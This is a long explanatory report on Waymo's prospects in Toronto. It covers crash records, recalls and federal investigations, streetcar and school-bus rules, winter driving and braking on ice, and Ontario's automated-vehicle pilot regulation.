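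Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that were serious enough to injure someone or deploy an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always overly cautious ones, such as stopping on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

Serious crashes since June fit the same pattern. In July, a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian and then crossed into the path of a Waymo, according to *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. In September, an SUV on the wrong side of the road hit a Waymo in the same city, and The Machine Record lists the SUV driver's alleged injuries as serious. On 16 November, a speeding driver in Phoenix hit a stopped Waymo and suffered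 life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record and local television reports.

None of these crashes suggests bad driving by Waymo, but all three could count against it because its method ignores fault. If police classify the injuries as serious, the number of serious-injury crashes would double from three to six in less than five months. Human drivers would have had about 16 such crashes over the distance Waymo drove in those months, assuming it kept adding mileage at its recent rate, so the overall reduction would fall from 95% to about 92%. A few more serious-injury crashes in the next update would therefore not mean that the cars had become dangerous.

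Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report them separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving an automated vehicle in the reports up to the end of 2024. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has now covered, which is so few that one or two crashes can change the result.

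Other critics object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argued that being safer than people is a poor standard, and that the IIHS study did not count cases of Waymo's cars stopping in bike lanes, passing school buses or blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own results, but the IIHS researchers partly agree with Streetsblog. They say a lower crash rate does not by itself make a service "safe". The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober taxi driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says no public data is good enough to compare its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

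Streetsblog also cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. A robotaxi trip probably reduces risk if it replaces an Uber trip, but could increase it if it replaces a subway trip.

### Recalls and federal investigations

Crash statistics also miss dangerous driving that hurts no one. Waymo had issued six recalls by June 2026, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). A robotaxi recall usually means the company changes the software. Earlier recalls dealt with low-speed collisions with gates, chains and telephone poles.

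Waymo issued the construction-zone recall after its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway work zones. Its safety committee reviewed six such incidents in late April 2026 and seven more in May, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reported that the incidents were in California and Arizona and that construction was under way in some of the lanes. NHTSA (2026) said the recall affected 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth-generation system, whose software might let a car enter a closed zone "and continue driving at speed".

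Waymo restricted freeway driving in May and decided on a recall on 8 June. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026). The updated software should avoid entering work zones and recognise when the car is already inside one. The second change is important because a car that enters a work zone without detecting it will not slow down or leave.

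A few weeks earlier, Waymo had recalled its cars because they could drive into flooded roads. From 20 April it used weather controls and map changes to stop them from operating when and where faster roads were more likely to flood, and on 24 April it decided on the recall (NHTSA, 2026). In both cases the company acted within weeks, first by restricting where the cars could drive. That is a sensible precaution, but it also means the cars had been driving in conditions they couldn't handle.

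Waymo's problem with school buses has lasted longer. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA investigated reports of Waymos passing such buses in Atlanta and Austin, and Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, saying that corrected software had reached the whole fleet by 17 November. Its recall filing listed no collisions. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Chen (2026) also reported the inquiry in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

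A second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, is investigating a crash from early 2026 in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries.

The school-bus inquiry is the most troubling of these for Toronto. Unlike floods, stopped school buses are routine, with obvious signals and a clear rule, and Waymo believed it had solved the problem. If NHTSA finds that the fix failed, the finding will show that a fleet can have an excellent injury record and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children. Ontario also requires drivers to stop for school buses with flashing red lights, so the same fault would matter in Toronto from the first day of service.

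### Streetcars, cyclists and construction

Toronto streetcars present a similar problem many times a day, wherever passengers have to cross a traffic lane. Ontario's Highway Traffic Act requires drivers coming up behind a streetcar that is letting people on or off to stop at least two metres behind the nearest open door and wait until the passengers are safely on board or at the side of the road. The rule does not apply where passengers have a designated safety zone, such as a raised island.

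Waymo's software has to recognise when a streetcar has stopped for passengers rather than for a red light. It also has to find the doors, determine whether the stop has an island, and wait for anyone who may be hidden behind another passenger. The map can show which stops have islands, but not that the transit agency moved a stop that morning.

Waymo already has some relevant experience in San Francisco, where streetcars and light-rail trains also let passengers off in the road at some stops, and California has a similar rule. But Waymo's published crash types have no category for streetcars, so its data cannot show how well its cars handle them. The crash figures also wouldn't include a Waymo that drove past open doors without touching anyone.

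Obeying the rule also carries a risk, because some Toronto drivers pass open streetcar doors and may run into a Waymo ahead if they expect it to do the same. Waymo's record is already weaker on rear-end collisions, which account for nearly half of its injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues estimated that other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but could not rule out that the rates were the same. Toronto should expect some of these collisions, but they are usually mild, and risking them is better than hitting a passenger.

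Estimates of the risk to cyclists differ. Waymo reports 86% fewer crashes that injure a cyclist than human drivers have. Teoh and colleagues found a rate 19% higher than the human one, but their figure rests on three crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Their comparison is also harsher, because companies have to report very minor contact with cyclists, which people seldom report to police, and because the human rate covers whole urban areas, including suburbs with few cyclists. Waymo's result deserves more weight because it covers over five times the distance and adjusts for where the cars drive. Even so, it rests on nine crashes, which is a small basis for assuring cyclists in another city that they would be safer.

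Waymo's comparison with human drivers would miss some of the danger to cyclists because it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo excludes these crashes because police data also leave out vehicles that were not touched. If a Waymo stopped in a bike lane to let someone out, and another driver hit a cyclist who was swerving around it, the crash would not count against Waymo. The same rule would apply to a human taxi driver who stopped there, so the comparison is even-handed, but a lower crash count does not show that robotaxis make fewer cyclists swerve.

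Waymo's cars will also encounter road work often in Toronto. Crews are building the Ontario Line, a subway under downtown, and utility and track work regularly closes other lanes. The spring recall concerned freeways, and Waymo has not said whether its Toronto service will use them. Traffic moves more slowly through city work zones, so a mistake is less likely to kill, but workers, cyclists and diverted pedestrians are within a few metres of the car. A flagger may also direct drivers to go against the signs. Obeying a ramp-closure sign is simpler, and Waymo's cars were still missing some of those signs in 2026.

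There are also good reasons to expect much of the record to carry over to Toronto. Waymo's biggest improvements are in collisions at intersections and crashes with pedestrians, which are central to Toronto's road-safety problem. Driverless cars also avoid speeding, drunk driving and phone distraction, and these advantages would be the same in Toronto as in Phoenix.

Atlanta is the best recent test of a move to a new city. Over its first 5.4 million driverless miles (8.7 million kilometres) there, Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer airbag crashes than the human benchmark, both statistically significant differences, according to Waymo (2026). Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quoted, said that consistent results across locations strengthen the conclusions. Early results can change with more driving. In Austin, the IIHS found no improvement based on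 two crashes in about 900,000 kilometres, but after another 33 million kilometres Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes. Neither city has streetcars like Toronto's, and Waymo says that none of the cities in its data gets appreciable snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places Waymo enters later.

### How soon Toronto could have its own answer

Toronto police publish data on collisions in which someone dies or suffers a serious injury, and record a few hundred in a typical year. That total is hard to turn into a benchmark for Waymo, because doing so requires knowing how far people drive on the streets Waymo serves and how many vehicles each collision involved. The definitions of a serious injury also differ, since Ontario police generally treat an injury as major if the person is admitted to hospital, while American officers judge severity at the scene. Human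 drivers in Toronto may well have a lower rate of serious collisions than those in Waymo's present cities, as fewer people die per kilometre driven in Canada than in the United States.

If Waymo launches in Toronto and drives *N* kilometres without a serious crash, its true rate of serious crashes is below about 3/*N* per kilometre, with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of driving *N* kilometres without a serious crash is *e*^(−*rN*), where *r* is the true rate per kilometre, and that chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3.

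Waymo has not announced a fleet size for Toronto, but 500 cars that each drove 200 kilometres a day would cover 36.5 million kilometres in a year. The upper limit would then be 3 divided by 36.5, or about 0.08 serious crashes per million kilometres. Whatever we can conclude from this about Waymo's safety depends on the crash rate of human drivers, and the human rates that Waymo uses for its American cities, converted to kilometres, lead to very different conclusions.

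| Human benchmark | Serious crashes per million km | Expected from people in 36.5 million km | What a year with none would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas | 0.13 | 4.8 | At least 37% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.24 | 8.8 | At least 66% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.09 | 3.4 | At least 12% fewer |
| Phoenix | 0.06 | 2.3 | No proven difference |

A year without a serious crash would therefore fall well short of confirming the 95% figure, and if Toronto's streets are as safe as Phoenix's, it would not prove any improvement. One serious crash, even if another driver caused it, would raise the upper limit to 0.13, about level with the benchmark for all five areas. At Waymo's American rate, the assumed fleet would have roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one serious crash in its first year. A fleet of 100 cars would need five years to cover the distance the assumed fleet would cover in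 that year.

Less severe crashes would give an answer much sooner. Over 36.5 million kilometres, drivers in Waymo's American cities would have about 85 crashes with a reported injury, while Waymo's cars would have about 15. A gap that wide would show up within months if Ontario collects comparable reports and Waymo publishes how far its cars drive.

Waymo must decide whether to remove the specialists before it has any of this evidence, and distance driven in supervised testing cannot replace that evidence, because the specialists are there to prevent crashes. But the same arithmetic works for events that are far more common than injuries. If Waymo's cars came up behind 3,000 streetcars with open doors and stopped correctly every time without a takeover, the true failure rate would be below about one in 1,000. A single car working a streetcar route could meet that many in a few months, so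 Waymo could publish this figure before it carries any passengers.

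## Whether the cars can drive through a Toronto winter

Waymo's American safety figures come from cities with little or no snow, while Toronto averages more than a metre a year. Winter driving was residents' top concern in the November poll. Waymo has tested in snow for years with people at the wheel, but this winter in Denver, its cars will carry the public without a driver in a city with regular snowfall for the first time. The Denver service opened to riders in September 2026.

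### Snow, ice and ploughing in Toronto

Environment Canada's downtown Toronto station recorded an average of about 122 centimetres of snow a year from 1981 to 2010, spread over 41 days. January is the snowiest month, with 37 centimetres on 12 days. Its average high is −0.7 °C and its low is −6.7 °C, so slush can melt in the afternoon and freeze again overnight. Freezing rain, which coats roads and sensors in clear ice, falls on several days in a typical winter.

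The city salts its main roads when snow begins to stick. It usually starts ploughing expressways at about 2.5 centimetres of snow, main roads at about 5 and residential streets at about 8. Ploughing the residential streets can take most of a day after the snow stops, so a single trip can start on packed snow, cross wet asphalt and end beside a snowbank. Ploughs push the snow aside, and the city hauls it away after heavy falls. In February 2025, more than 50 centimetres fell in under two weeks, and crews then spent weeks removing the banks.

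Denver gets about as much snow as Toronto. It averages 56 inches (142 centimetres) a year, or 47 inches (119 centimetres) at its airport, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. But Denver's strong sun tends to clear the streets quickly between storms. Detroit, with about 114 centimetres a year and the same damp Great Lakes weather, is a closer match for Toronto.

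### Falling snow, dirty sensors and hidden lanes

A snowflake a few metres away can reflect a lidar pulse and register as a solid point. It also scatters light that would have reached the object behind it, so that object's reflection is weaker. Radar has less trouble with snow because its waves are about four millimetres long, thousands of times longer than lidar's, and pass through most of it. But radar gives a much coarser picture, so it can't simply replace lidar in a storm.

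Software can filter snow out of lidar data by deleting points that have no neighbours, because a snowflake usually returns one isolated point while a pedestrian returns a cluster. But lidar points spread out with distance, so a simple filter also deletes faraway cars. In 2018, Charron, Phillips and Waslander published a filter that searches a wider area for neighbours when a point is farther away. It removed most of the snow and kept far more of the real objects than earlier filters had.

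Researchers can test such methods on the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (Pitropov et al., 2021), which contains 7,000 labelled frames from a University of Waterloo test car that drove in Ontario in winter with eight cameras and a lidar. In tests on snowy recordings like these, software trained in clear weather generally misses more vehicles and pedestrians, and training it on snowy recordings partly corrects this. Experts interviewed in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) said Waymo can solve these problems but will need more data and time.

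Snow that sticks to a sensor is worse than snow in the air because it blocks the same part of the view until something removes it. Frances Zhu, who studies automated systems at the Colorado School of Mines, made this point in Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*. Toronto also spreads more than 100,000 tonnes of salt in a typical winter, and the spray dries into a white film. A person can drive with a dirty car as long as the windows, mirrors and lights are clear, but a Waymo has to keep dozens of small lenses and covers clean.

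Lane markings hidden by snow are less of a problem for Waymo than for ordinary driver-assistance systems because its cars carry a map. In the University of Minnesota's *Professor Rajamani Weighs in on Waymo's Debut in Winter Weather Testing*, engineering professor Rajesh Rajamani discussed the company's arrival in Minneapolis and explained that lidar and digital maps can guide a car when the lines aren't visible. He also expected heavy snowfall to limit when the cars can operate.

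The best local evidence is encouraging. Burnett and colleagues at the University of Toronto recorded the same suburban route repeatedly over a year, in sun, rain and snow, and published the recordings as the Boreas dataset. In 2022 they used it to compare lidar and radar for locating a car on a map. Lidar was the most accurate even during a snowstorm, although they had expected radar to do better in bad weather. The experiment tested only whether a car can work out where it is. That is easier than spotting a child behind a snowbank, because buildings and poles stay in place.

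A map of the painted lanes also helps little when nobody is driving in them. After a storm, people follow the ruts left by earlier cars, and three lanes can become two. A car that keeps to its mapped lane may then straddle the lanes other drivers are using. Zhu said that automated cars have to rely on surrounding vehicles as well as maps in these conditions, and that they struggle with uneven ploughing and subtle cues such as the edge of a snowbank. Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that partly covered signs could also confuse software without specific training, according to SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming*. The map can show the car a permanent stop sign hidden by snow, but it doesn't include temporary signs.

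Snowbanks also cover the kerb, narrow the lanes and leave parked cars further out in the road, sometimes far enough to block a streetcar. A Waymo picking someone up beside a snowbank could block one too. Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, told Westword in March 2026 that the company was still working on how to choose pickup points around snowbanks and how to fit its operations around road maintenance and closures.

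Those closures matter in Toronto because crews removing snow at night are in effect a moving work zone, and Waymo's cars are known to have trouble with work zones. In November 2026, California temporarily barred Waymo from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which three driverless cars entered an active construction zone, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The ban was unrelated to snow, but it came five months after Waymo began updating its software to fix the work-zone problem.

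People behave differently in winter too. Pedestrians walk in the road when nobody has cleared the sidewalk, and they look around less when their hoods are up. Cyclists move into traffic when snow fills the bike lane. Drivers slide through stop signs while trying to stop. Prediction software trained on data from Phoenix and Los Angeles will have had few examples of this behavior. Eran Ofir, who runs the automated-driving company Imagry, told Smart Cities Dive that long nights and low winter sun, which can blind cameras, are also problems.

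Cold also reduces the range of electric cars. When the American Automobile Association tested five models in 2019, they lost an average of 41% of their range with the heater on at −7 °C, which is close to Toronto's average January low. Newer cars with heat pumps lose less, but a taxi loses heat whenever its doors open and also has to power its sensors and computers. The main effect is that fewer taxis are available when more people want rides, because the cars spend more time charging. Karp listed charging in freezing temperatures among the things Waymo was still working out. An ice storm could stop charging altogether by cutting off electricity. The one in December 2013 left about 300,000 Toronto Hydro customers without power.

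### Braking on ice

Even with perfect sensors, a car still has to stop, and its braking distance depends on grip. Friction can slow a car with a force of at most *μmg*, where *m* is the car's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and *μ* is the friction coefficient, a measure of grip. To stop, the brakes have to remove the car's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², over the braking distance *d*. Setting *μmgd* equal to ½*mv*² gives

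*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*)

Mass cancels out, so a heavy van and a small car with the same grip need the same distance to brake from the same speed. That distance grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it.

In a 2001 review of friction measurements, Wallman and Åström of VTI, Sweden's road research institute, gave ranges of 0.8 to 1.0 for dry roads, 0.7 to 0.8 for wet roads, 0.20 to 0.30 for packed snow, 0.15 to 0.30 for black ice and 0.05 to 0.10 for wet ice. The table uses a cautious 0.7 for a dry road. At 40 km/h, a common speed limit in central Toronto, *v* is 11.1 metres per second.

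| Surface | μ | Braking distance from 40 km/h | Speed at which a car could still stop in 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.7 | 9 m | 40 km/h |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 25 m | 24 km/h |
| Ice | 0.15 | 42 m | 19 km/h |
| Wet ice | 0.10 | 63 m | 15 km/h |

A car travelling at 40 km/h on a dry road would have to slow to about 19 km/h on ice to stop in the same distance. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity cancels about a third of the grip available on ice, so a car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 63 metres to stop instead of 42.

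A Waymo also has to follow other cars at a greater distance. If the car ahead brakes on a salted patch and stops in 9 metres while the Waymo behind it is on ice, the Waymo needs 33 metres more to stop. At 40 km/h, that is a three-second gap, not counting reaction time. Other drivers are likely to cut into it, and the Waymo then has to drop back again.

Ice also reduces the software's advantage over people. Suppose a person takes 1.5 seconds to react and the software takes half a second. At 40 km/h, the quicker reaction saves 11 metres. That shortens the total stopping distance by 43% on a dry road, from about 26 metres to 15, but by only 19% on ice, from about 59 metres to 48. Software that never gets distracted still helps in winter, but stopping in time depends much more on whether the car had already slowed down.

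To do that, the car has to know how slippery the road is before it brakes. Zhu told Westword that black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". A car can also measure grip by noticing when its wheels start to slip, but only on the road it is already on. Steven Waslander leads WinTOR, a University of Toronto research programme on winter driving with six faculty members and 30 researchers, according to Changing Lanes' *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions*. The newsletter's interview with Waslander describes how a car has much less time to correct a mistake on a slippery road, and how its response has to fit the surface exactly.

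### Waymo's all-weather system

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), published a year before the company announced its Toronto plan, describes snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, that affect visibility and the road surface differently. Waymo's sixth-generation system automatically cleans and heats the sensors to keep them clear, so that a car doesn't have to pull over whenever slush hits it. According to Westword, Waymo also wrote new radar software to track objects through rain and snow, and redesigned the lidar to work better in bad weather.

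The software then classifies the road surface as snow, slush, ice or normal pavement. When it detects less grip, it reduces speed and changes how the car accelerates and brakes. It also uses the behavior of other road users, for example when they avoid a blocked street. Cars share what they detect with the rest of the local fleet, so one car that slips on a bridge can warn those behind it. Waymo had been developing parts of this for years, and its post on weather research described using raindrops on the sensors' windows to identify the weather (Waymo, 2022).

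Sharing reports of icy patches gives the cars an advantage over human drivers, who each have to find the ice themselves. But sharing works best with many cars on the same streets, and the fleet may be small in its first winter. The reports can also miss new ice, because a wet bridge can freeze after the last car has crossed it.

Waymo tests the system on public roads, on closed courses where engineers deliberately make the car lose traction, and in simulation. After a rare storm in New Orleans, it simulated driving there in snow. Simulation lets Waymo practise winter driving in summer, but the results are only as accurate as its model of how tires behave on ice. The company did not say which tires its cars use. Winter tires improve grip on snow and ice, but Ontario, unlike Quebec, does not require them.

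The post also contains no failure rates and no snow depth at which the cars would stop. Waymo said it had "clear guidelines" on when its vehicles operate but did not publish them. Waymo tells Torontonians on its website that it is still "building" the sixth-generation system to drive safely in diverse weather, although the system already carries riders in Denver.

### What the cars have done in snow

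Waymo has tested in cold weather since 2012, including around Lake Tahoe, and began driving with a safety driver on public roads in the Detroit area in late 2017, according to Fortune (2017). When it entered Minneapolis, Waymo (2025) listed Michigan's Upper Peninsula, California's Sierra Nevada and upstate New York as its snow-testing sites. By October 2025 it had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow.

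That is less than 160,000 kilometres, or under 0.1% of the driverless distance Waymo reported in the same post. At the benchmark rate for Waymo's American cities, human drivers would average less than one injury crash over that distance. The testing can show that the cars can drive in snow, but the distance is far too short to show that they crash less than people do. Waymo also did not say how much of the total was manual driving and how much was supervised testing.

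The record by city is easier to separate.

| City | Winter | Who was at the wheel | What the winter offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 2025–26 | Waymo staff | Hottest, driest winter in nearly a century |
| Detroit | 2025–26 | Trained specialists | Great Lakes snow |
| Minneapolis | 2025–26 | Waymo staff | "Routine snowstorms", according to Waymo |
| Denver | 2026–27 | Nobody, with public riders | Just beginning |
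| Detroit | 2026–27 | Nobody in some cars, tests only | Just beginning |
| Toronto | 2026–27 | People driving manually so far | Just beginning |

Waymo brought both generations of its system to Denver in the autumn of 2025, as Waymo (2025) had announced. It told The Denver Gazette (2025) that it had trained the newer generation for harsher weather but still had to validate it. Denver then had little snow that winter. Fish reports in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* that the cars still had people in the driver's seat, and that Waymo pointed to lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast as its real tests that season. In early March 2026, Waymo released videos of its cars driving through snow in six cities, including Denver and Detroit. Waymo chose which videos to release, so they don't show how often a specialist had to take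 over.

Waymo removed the specialists from its Denver cars in summer, even though the previous winter had given the system little snow to drive in locally. In July 2026, the company said it would soon run the cars without a specialist, at first only for employees. Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, reported that by late August dozens of the cars had been carrying employees for more than a month and often drove with nobody inside. Public rides began on 1 September in an area of 60 square miles (155 square kilometres), according to Prentzel (2026) in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*.

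Karp answered that what one car learns "benefits the entire fleet". That is reasonable for recognising slush or a snow-covered car, which look much the same in Minneapolis and Denver. It is less convincing for situations that few other cities have. Driving in Denver won't teach the software how people get off a Toronto streetcar when a snowbank is between them and the sidewalk.

Detroit is a step behind Denver. When Waymo (2025) announced its plans for the city, it said it had regularly tested there in winter and had made progress in heavier snow. Specialists were still at the wheel in April 2026 (Axios, *Waymo speeds across America, including in Detroit*, 2026). Driverless cars appeared downtown in early October (Kast and Grainer, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, 2026), so they will face a Great Lakes winter before Toronto's cars do. Tesla is also bringing camera-only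 robotaxis to the Detroit area (WJR, *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?*, 2026). Comparing them with Waymo's cars over the same winter should give some idea of how much lidar and radar help in snow.

In Minneapolis, both the law and the weather are holding Waymo back. The Minnesota legislature failed to agree on rules for driverless cars in 2026, and a co-chair of the state House transportation committee says current law does not allow them, according to CBS News' *Waymo's future in Twin Cities uncertain*. Waymo can keep collecting data there with people at the wheel, but it might not run driverless tests this winter in the snowiest weather in its programme.

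### Stopping the service in storms

Waymo can set its operating limits to exclude the worst weather, and Ontario's pilot also puts conditions on driverless testing in bad weather. In 2025, a Waymo spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that for the immediate future the company would pause in snowfall, as a cautious driver would. When Waymo opened in Denver, it did not say whether the cars would drive in snow, according to TNW.

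Waymo already suspends service in heavy rain. In May 2026, it did so in Dallas, Austin, Houston and San Antonio because of severe weather, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas*. The Dallas service was only three months old, and Waymo cited flash floods and said it was working on improvements, according to KERA News' *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in Dallas amid weather, safety concerns* (2026). The suspensions came a month after Waymo introduced weather controls as part of its flooding recall.

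Two pauses in the San Francisco area in November show why it matters when Waymo suspends service in bad weather. On 18 November, Waymo stopped its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it shut down across the Bay Area at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms and unusually high tides. The second pause also left people without rides, but it didn't leave cars blocking the road. The mayor, who had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, thanked the company.

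The same problem would be worse in a Toronto snowstorm, when a stopped car could block ploughs on a side street as well as hold up streetcars. Waymo would need to get its cars off the road before the snow became too deep for them, so it would have to act on a forecast. Forecasters usually see a large storm coming a day or more ahead, but it is harder to predict where narrow snow squalls off the Great Lakes will hit.

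How much snow disrupts service for riders depends on how cautious the rule is. Toronto averages about 36 days with measurable snowfall among the 121 days from December to March, according to Environment Canada. If Waymo stopped for all of them, it would be closed on nearly 30% of those 121 days, making it a poor choice for commuters. If it stopped only for snowfalls of five centimetres or more, it would probably close on fewer than ten days, an inconvenience similar to a cancelled flight.

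If a storm stopped the service, some riders would be affected more than others. Waymo wrote that winter is when people need reliable transportation most. A blind person who depends on the service may find an icy sidewalk much harder to walk on than a clear one, and would have to look for a taxi when many other people were looking too. If robotaxis had by then drawn away enough riders that some human drivers had quit, fewer drivers would be available to take over during the storm.

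Pausing service during snowfall is also not enough, because the sky clears within a day but ruts, refrozen slush and snowbanks can last for weeks in a winter like 2025. Waymo cannot run a useful service in Toronto if it closes for that long, so its cars must be able to drive safely on streets partly covered in snow, even if they never drive in a blizzard.

Pausing service on the most dangerous days would also make Waymo's crash rate look better against its annual human benchmarks, which include people who drive through storms. A pause makes riders safer if they stay home, but not if they take an Uber instead. A fair comparison for Toronto would use human crash rates only from the hours when Waymo was operating.

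### How many winters fit before 2028

Waymo will have one full Toronto winter, 2026–27, and the first weeks of another before 2028 begins. If it carries its first riders in the summer or autumn of 2028, it will have had two full winters. But the software may drive in fewer winters than that, because people were still driving the cars manually in early December 2026. If supervised testing starts only after the snow has melted, the software will first drive in a Toronto winter at the end of 2027.

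The first winter could also be less useful if the Jaguars have fifth-generation sensors. The cars could record how snowbanks change the streets, but Waymo couldn't learn from them whether its newer sensors stay clean when exposed to Toronto's road salt.

A winter can also be mild, as Denver's was. Toronto's own winter of 2023–24 was among the warmest on record. Waymo has at most two winters to work with, so one mild season could halve the local evidence.

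Even a normal winter would provide little evidence on crashes. If Waymo ran 50 test cars for 150 kilometres on each of the 36 snowy days between December and March, they would cover 270,000 kilometres. At the American benchmark rate, human drivers would average less than one injury crash over that distance, or about one if snow doubled the rate. As with streetcar stops, Waymo would learn more from events that happen more often, such as skids, takeovers and blocked sensors.

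A cautious schedule would use one winter for supervised testing and the next for driverless testing without the public. Waymo could still follow it if supervised testing starts by about January 2027 and Ontario permits driverless runs the following winter. Judging by Denver, Waymo may not wait that long. It opened to the public there after one nearly snowless winter of testing with staff at the wheel, before its cars had driven through a winter without staff. If it does the same in Toronto, the service could open in the summer of 2028 and close on the first snowy day of December.

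## What Ontario must approve before driverless rides can begin

Ontario has approved Waymo to join the province's testing pilot, but neither has announced permission for driverless cars or paid rides. The regulation behind the pilot expires on 13 October 2027. Ontario could extend it with a one-sentence amendment, as it did in 2025, but would still have to decide whether a taxi service can count as a test.

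### How the Ontario pilot works

Ontario Regulation 306/15, *Pilot Project* on automated vehicles, prohibits driving a Level 4 car on a public road unless the Registrar has approved its owner for testing and the car is "being driven only for testing purposes". The rule applies even when the automated system is off. If Waymo's mapping cars already had its driving system on board, the company therefore needed approval even to map the streets with people driving.

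Anyone in the driver's seat legally counts as the driver, even while the software is steering. During supervised testing, the specialist has to stay in the seat and monitor the car, and the ordinary rules of the road apply. If a Waymo drove past open streetcar doors, police could presumably charge the specialist.

| What Waymo wants to do | What it needs under the present rules |
|---|---|
| Map streets with people driving | Approval to test |
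| Let the system drive with a specialist in the seat | The same approval |
| Run cars with nobody in the driver's seat | Separate approval for driverless testing |
| Charge the public for rides | Unclear, because the rules don't mention fares |
| Do any of this after 13 October 2027 | An extended or new regulation |

The Registrar can attach any condition to an approval and can refuse an application if the testing might be unsafe or unlawful. The Registrar can also revoke an approval if the company breaks a condition or gave false or incomplete information, or if future testing looks unsafe, even if there has been no crash. A revocation takes effect when the company receives notice, which for an email means the next business day, so Ontario could close a robotaxi service that quickly even if thousands of people relied on it.

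The ministry has already stopped one test because of a crash in another. In late 2021, Toronto was preparing an automated shuttle for passengers in West Rouge, in the city's east end, when a different self-driving shuttle crashed in Whitby and injured a man. The ministry then suspended its approval for the Toronto trial as well, according to CTV News. The Whitby shuttle was in manual mode at the time, according to the City of Toronto staff report *Automated Vehicle Pilot Deployment in Toronto Under the Highway Traffic Act* (2025). Waymo could lose months because of another company's crash, even if a person was driving.

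Waymo's fleet would probably be the largest the Ontario Ministry of Transportation has supervised under this pilot. The ministry's *Automated Vehicles (AVs) in Ontario* (2025) counted 15 participants since 2016, but only Gatik, Magna and the University of Waterloo were still active in June 2025. The 15 include companies that tested with a driver, although Forster described them all as approved to test driverless vehicles.

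### What Waymo's approval covers

BNN Bloomberg reported Waymo's admission to the pilot but did not say whether the approval covers driverless testing or only testing with a driver.

Ontario approves automated vehicle testing in general and driverless testing separately. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Pilot Application Form* (2023) has one space for the Registrar to approve general testing and another for driverless testing. A company that already has the general approval must complete the whole form again before it can remove the driver, according to the ministry's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Pilot Application Guide* (2023). Waymo could have applied for both at once, but since it plans to start with mapping and specialists, it most likely has only the general approval and will have to apply again.

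In the guide, the ministry tells applicants to expect an answer within 5 to 10 business days. Approval for a driverless taxi fleet would probably take longer. When Magna applied to test its delivery vehicles, the ministry sent the application to city staff for comment, and Magna met with the staff twice, once for a two-hour workshop.

### Conditions for removing the driver

To test without a driver, Waymo would have to declare, based on earlier tests, that its technology is safe and effective, and state its operating limits. The form gives closed-course testing as an example of sufficient evidence, which is a low standard for a car that will drive among streetcars and cyclists. Waymo's American record is much stronger evidence, and the ministry can also request video or a demonstration in traffic.

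Waymo would have to accept full liability and insure each car for at least $5 million, compared with $200,000 for ordinary drivers in Ontario. A senior executive at its insurer would have to sign an undertaking that the policy covers injuries and damage whether or not the car or its technology was at fault. Under the regulation, someone injured by a driverless car can recover losses from its owner, but less if they were partly to blame.

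Waymo would also have to give the ministry, the city clerk, police and other first responders a plan for how its cars will deal with emergency vehicles, police officers and work zones. It would have to tell the city in writing where it will test. Each car would need signs at the front and rear and a copy of the approval in plain view, and the remote operator would need a copy too. Waymo would need further consent from the ministry to use provincial highways such as the 401. This requirement would affect many trips to Pearson airport.

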